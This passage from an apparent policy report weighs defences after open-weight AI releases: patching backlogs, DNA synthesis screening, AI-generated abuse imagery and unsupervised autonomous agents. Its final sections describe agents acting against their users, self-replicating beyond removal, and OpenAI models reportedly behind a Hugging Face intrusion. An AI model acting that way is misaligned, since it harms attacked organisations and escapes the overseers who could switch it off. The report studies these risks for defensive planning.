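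In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools. The programme had therefore reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Its benefits spread further, because repairing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs the repair. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

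OpenAI's equivalent programme is called Daybreak. OpenAI says its scanning tool has covered more than 30,000 codebases since March and that human reviewers have marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that number. In August it added two levels of access for approved defenders, and its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) warns that defenders have less and less time to prepare.

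### From finding a flaw to writing a fix

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. It publishes a running count of what happened to the results (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
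| Reported to maintainers, checked or unchecked | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them and less than 2% of all the flaws the models had found. In May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then (14%), and Anthropic expected many more fixes as its 90-day disclosure deadline approached. The 12% and 14% figures cover different sets of flaws, and many of the later reports were recent, but there is no sign in these figures that maintainers are catching up.

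Human labour limits how quickly flaws get fixed. Outside firms have to reproduce each flaw before they report it, and maintainers then take two weeks on average to fix a serious one. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked for everything at once, and by October Anthropic had sent those maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic later lowered its totals because many reports were duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

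Unchecked reports move the work of checking from Anthropic to the volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen of those described no vulnerability, and he confirmed six as low-severity flaws. So the security firms' figure of 94% real flaws is a poor guide to what a maintainer can expect from unchecked reports.

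Outsiders also dispute the number of fixes. Poireault reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 in Anthropic's public ledger in November, 15 more than in September. Poireault also reports Garrity's view that the programme is overwhelming maintainers. The ledger is an imperfect measure of speed, since VulnCheck noted in an earlier analysis that Anthropic had updated it only twice, in bulk. But nobody has explained why Anthropic's own total is almost three times Garrity's count.

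Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, had complained about the data months earlier. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic says that publishing the details would endanger users who have not yet installed the fixes. This is a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but it doesn't justify leaving two conflicting totals unexplained.

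Companies repair their own code much faster. Business customers used another Anthropic tool to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is largely because a company can change its own program without waiting for a volunteer to read a report.

### From writing a fix to installing it

Millions of users then have to install each fix, and estimates of how long this takes vary widely. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* gives Microsoft's figures for different types of machine. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) covers customers of Synack, a security-testing company. CyberScoop reports Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* summarises one by the credit-rating agency.

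| Systems or organisations | Time to fix |
|---|---|
| Windows workstations (Microsoft) | Median of about two weeks |
| Windows servers (Microsoft) | Median of over a month |
| Synack's customers, 2025 | Mean of 38 days, down from 63 |
| Known exploited flaws, 2025 (Verizon) | Median of 43 days, up from 32 |
| Linux servers and Mac applications (Microsoft) | Can exceed ten weeks |
| Known exploited flaws (Moody's) | Median of 87 days |
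| Network appliances (Microsoft) | Can exceed a year |

Synack's customers became faster at fixing flaws in the same year that the organisations in Verizon's study became slower. Those organisations completely fixed 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. Synack's customers pay for regular testing, so well-prepared organisations may be improving while the rest fall behind.

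Finding more flaws also gives everyone more fixes to install. Microsoft repaired 622 flaws in July 2026, roughly three times as many as in June, according to CrowdStrike's *July 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that Microsoft expects known but unrepaired flaws to pile up for several years.

These times can be set against the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail hosted ones at hacking. Suppose that organisations install fixes at a constant rate, with the median of 87 days that Moody's found. The share still exposed $t$ days after a fix appears is

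$$2^{-t/87}.$$

If a hosted model finds a flaw and a fix is ready the same day, 38% of organisations will still be exposed after four months and 18% after seven. If the maintainers need 90 days to produce the fix, 78% will still be exposed after four months and 38% after seven. A large minority of organisations, and perhaps most, would therefore still be vulnerable when the public could download a model able to find the same flaw.

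That comparison overstates how much time defenders have, because the open-weight lag gives users no extra time when attackers work from the published code of a fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026. On average the attacks started three days after disclosure, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week (Help Net Security, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). VulnCheck found a median of 80 days, down from 120, so the delay depends heavily on which flaws a company counts.

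Defenders can avoid much of the danger by quickly fixing the few flaws that attackers are likely to use. Cybernews reports that attackers are known to have used only about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 flaws disclosed since 1999. They prefer those that let them take over a system. AI may weaken this defence by making it easier to write attacks for flaws that were not worth the effort before, but there is little sign of that yet. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked mentioned AI as a working part of an attack, and its head of intelligence says that an explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized".

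### Computers that nobody will patch

Some systems stay vulnerable long after a fix exists. Detectify, which scans companies' internet-facing systems, found that public bodies resolved only 8.3% of serious flaws within 90 days of detection, compared with 46.2% at makers of consumer goods. At that rate, public bodies would still have about 81% of those flaws after seven months. Detectify's chief executive, quoted in Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026), gives reasons including old equipment, slow procurement, too few specialists and services that cannot safely go offline. Some of the unresolved flaws may not matter, because a serious flaw can sit on an unimportant machine or behind other protections.

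Even perfect patching would leave attackers other ways in, such as impersonating someone to get an employee's password. Of the intrusions that Microsoft's staff investigated in the year to June 2026, 23% began with phishing and 24% with an attack on a public-facing application.

Hospitals and councils therefore need protections that work even when a flaw remains unpatched. Anthropic recommends standard measures from the US and British cybersecurity agencies, such as a second proof of identity at login, safer default settings and detailed logs. Some of these defences are decades old, and the obstacle is getting the weakest organisations to adopt them.

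### Defences against a biological attack

Causing an epidemic takes materials and laboratory skill as well as instructions, so defenders can act even if a published model supplies good instructions. They can make the materials harder to buy, notice an outbreak early, stop people from inhaling the pathogen and vaccinate them. Only the first of these can prevent an attack.

**DNA synthesis screening.** Researchers order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate purpose. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen, says its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. They would not necessarily stop 80% of attackers, because a determined buyer will look for a seller outside the group.

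The law has not closed this gap. A 2024 US framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, but did not bind every seller. An executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Compulsory screening needs legislation and enforcement but no scientific breakthrough, which makes it one of the easier biological defences to extend.

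Screening software has to keep up with AI design tools. In *Science* in 2025, an international team showed that such tools could produce sequences that the software missed, and helped the suppliers repair it. On average, the repaired versions flagged about 97% of the AI-designed sequences that seemed most likely to work as harmful proteins.

Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that US export law makes that sort of work harder. Showing controlled biological information to a foreign colleague counts as an export even if both people are in the same American office. A licence can take a month or more, while AI companies try to finish their safety tests in weeks. A company may therefore leave foreign experts out, test less or risk breaking the law. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend clear guidance and a narrow exemption for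 biosecurity tests.

**Disease surveillance.** Most monitoring of sewage and patients covers a set list of diseases. Laboratories can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal an unexpected pathogen, but few places do this routinely. Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak 30 days sooner means responding when there are one sixty-fourth as many cases.

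**Protective equipment.** A respirator that meets the American N95 standard filters out at least 95% of test particles, and it works the same way against natural and engineered pathogens. Governments can therefore store respirators years in advance without knowing what an AI model will be able to design, but they have often stored too few. In March 2020, US health officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country would need in a severe pandemic.

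**Vaccines.** Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain and the United States authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time from sequence to vaccine to 100 days. Even then, if cases doubled every five days, they could in principle double 20 times, or grow a millionfold, before a vaccine was ready. Distribution takes longer still. At the end of 2021, fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose.

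An open-weight lag of several months does not help anyone develop a vaccine against an unknown disease, because the work can start only when somebody has identified the pathogen. Governments can use the time to buy respirators, improve ventilation, expand surveillance and make screening compulsory. They could do all of this now, whatever developers publish.

### Whether biology favours the attacker

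Dario Amodei argues in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that attackers have a strong advantage in biology. A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to quickly organise detection, treatment and vaccination for huge numbers of people. The COVID-19 pandemic supports his argument. It killed millions of people even though governments spent enormous sums and scientists produced vaccines faster than ever before.

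His critics can point out that getting that far is hard. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed nobody. Good written advice may not help a beginner much if most failures come from poor technique.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps needed to produce a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

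This is better evidence than any written test, and it counts against the idea that chatbots had already turned beginners into competent virologists. But it does not show that AI made no difference, because so few people finished in either group that a trial of this size had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate above 20%. The AI group also did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

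The trial is also out of date for new releases. Open-weight models matched the general ability of mid-2025 hosted models within months, so the result is informative about models that people could download by early 2026. It is of little use for judging GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. No one seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026.

The trial by Hong and colleagues measured whether a novice can do the laboratory work, while Amodei's argument is about what happens after somebody releases a contagious pathogen, so the two are compatible. If AI removes the difficulties of the laboratory work, current defences against a release are inadequate. A government should therefore take the trial as a sign that it may still have time, and spend that time on defences that do not depend on which pathogen is released.

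### Images of child sexual abuse

People have been able to run open-weight image generators on their own computers since 2022, so this harm shows what happens after several years without effective safeguards in the model. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, examined a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. IWF analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

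The quality has improved since then, and offenders have moved on to video. The IWF found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, more than 260 times as many. These are counts of what analysts discovered, so better searching may explain some of the rise. AI material was still a small part of the problem in 2024, when it appeared in 245 of the roughly 291,000 reports that the IWF confirmed as containing abuse, but a harm that grows this fast is not under control.

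Platforms find most known child abuse images by matching their digital fingerprints against a list, and can automatically block copies of any image an analyst has added. A newly generated image is not on the list, and an offender can make thousands of them. Software that classifies unfamiliar images can help, but it makes mistakes, so people have to review the results. Investigators also lose time trying to identify and rescue children who may not exist.

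**Platform duties.** Since March 2025 Britain's Online Safety Act has required online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. This gives large companies a strong reason to remove abuse images, but the Act does not affect someone who makes them at home and keeps them there. Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not help much either.

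**Criminal law.** Realistic computer-made abuse images have been a crime in Britain since the 1990s. In February 2025 Europol announced that police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 in a case involving fully AI-generated material. The offenders had paid to join a website, which gave police a list to follow, but a person who uses a downloaded model alone leaves no such trail.

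US constitutional law also protects some private possession. In the same month, a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling to dismiss a charge of possessing AI-made obscene images at home. The man still faced charges of producing and distributing such images. Where courts accept the judge's reasoning, prosecutors have to wait until an offender shares the images or approaches a child.

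The law has hindered prevention. A British developer that tested whether its model could make abuse images risked committing an offence itself, so in November 2025 the government proposed letting approved organisations run such tests. The tests could improve future models, but older ones will remain available.

When a hosted model causes the same kind of harm, its provider can restrict it. In January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's hosted model, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people, some of them children. Under pressure from several governments, X restricted the feature within weeks. The restrictions were late and incomplete, but they applied to every user at once, unlike any change to a downloadable image generator.

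Society has therefore not regained control over who can make these images. It can partly limit their spread, because platforms can remove them and police can close forums. This matters because each new viewer adds to the harm done to a real child whose face appears in the picture. However, the images are harmful and criminal before anyone shares them, and no existing defence reliably prevents a person with a laptop from making them.

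### Autonomous systems without an overseer

An autonomous system can do harm without a person directing each step. Someone could give an open-weight agent a goal, money and internet access and then stop supervising it, or a copy could start acting against its user's instructions. Either way, the people harmed would have to find the machine running it and get someone to switch it off.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a comparatively easy case, because OpenAI could deactivate its own models. Even so, five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of the intrusion and OpenAI's announcement that its models were responsible. If the agents had been running on computers rented under a false name, no developer could have stopped them.

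Criminals have begun to automate attacks. The first documented case of automated extortion with ransomware came in early July, according to Help Net Security. PromptLock, a ransomware prototype, used an open-weight model running on the attacker's own equipment to write its scripts, so no AI company could see or refuse the requests. So far these systems have not operated independently for long. Help Net Security reports that people still chose the targets and goals in the cases Rapid7 documented.

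Several groups could notice an unsupervised system. The owners of the networks it attacks may see the intrusion, cloud companies may see unusual activity from a customer whose identity they cannot confirm, and banks may see suspicious payments. Running costs also limit the largest models. The processors that the compressed Kimi K3 needs rent for about $32 an hour, so one copy would cost about $280,000 a year, which the system would have to earn, steal or receive from a supporter. A smaller model would cost far less to run.

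Stopping one copy may not be enough if the system can start others. Suppose that each copy creates new ones at a rate $b$ and defenders remove copies at a rate $d$. The number after time $t$ is then

$$N(t)=N_0\,e^{(b-d)t}.$$

The number of copies falls only if defenders remove them faster than the system creates them. If the number would otherwise double every four weeks, defenders would have to find and remove more than about 16% of the copies each week. This would be easy if most copies ran with a few cooperative cloud companies, and much harder if they ran on thousands of hacked computers in countries that do not cooperate.

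UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success on simplified tests of self-replication rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests used hosted models in controlled environments, and passing them does not show that a system could survive people's attempts to remove it. There is even less evidence about defence. A 2025 RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three last resorts: shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and sending other software to hunt the system. It found serious problems with all three, and the first two would do enormous damage.

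More ordinary measures would be cheaper to test. A government could run a harmless agent on rented machines, without telling the cloud companies which customer it was, and measure how long they took to find it and shut it down. It could then repeat the exercise across borders. No such exercise seems to have been published, so nobody can compare the rate of removal with the rate of copying. Infosecurity Magazine reports Moody's view that the barriers to fully autonomous attacks, such as computing costs and restricted access to the best models, are probably temporary.

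### Where control can be restored most fully

Defenders have the best prospects against **computer attack**. They can repair the target permanently, use the same models as attackers and recover from many of the losses. Their weaknesses are human, such as too few people to check reports and too many organisations that install fixes late. A country could reduce these weaknesses with more money and staff. Well-defended parts of the economy may become safer than they were before AI, while data held by schools, hospitals and small public bodies may become less safe.

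**Biological attack** comes second. An attacker still needs materials and skill, and respirators and clean air work just as well after somebody publishes a better model. But many of the defences exist only in small quantities or under voluntary rules. The standard of success is also much higher. Most people would call preventing half the damage from hacking an improvement, but preventing half the deaths in an engineered pandemic could still leave millions dead. A government should therefore probably spend its next pound on biology, even though computer security offers the better chance of success.

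**Autonomous systems** rank third, but confidence in that ranking is low because few people have tested a response. An unsupervised system has to use computers, money and networks that belong to somebody, which gives defenders places to intervene. The best open-weight models still trail hosted ones at long attacks, so defenders may have a short time left to run exercises to test a response.

**Abuse imagery** comes last because its makers need almost nothing from anyone else. They can generate an image offline on an ordinary computer, without ordering materials, entering a network or contacting a victim. Better detection and more arrests could reduce sharing and discourage some people from making the images. Neither would restore the situation of early 2022, when an offender without artistic skill could not produce a realistic picture of a particular child on demand.
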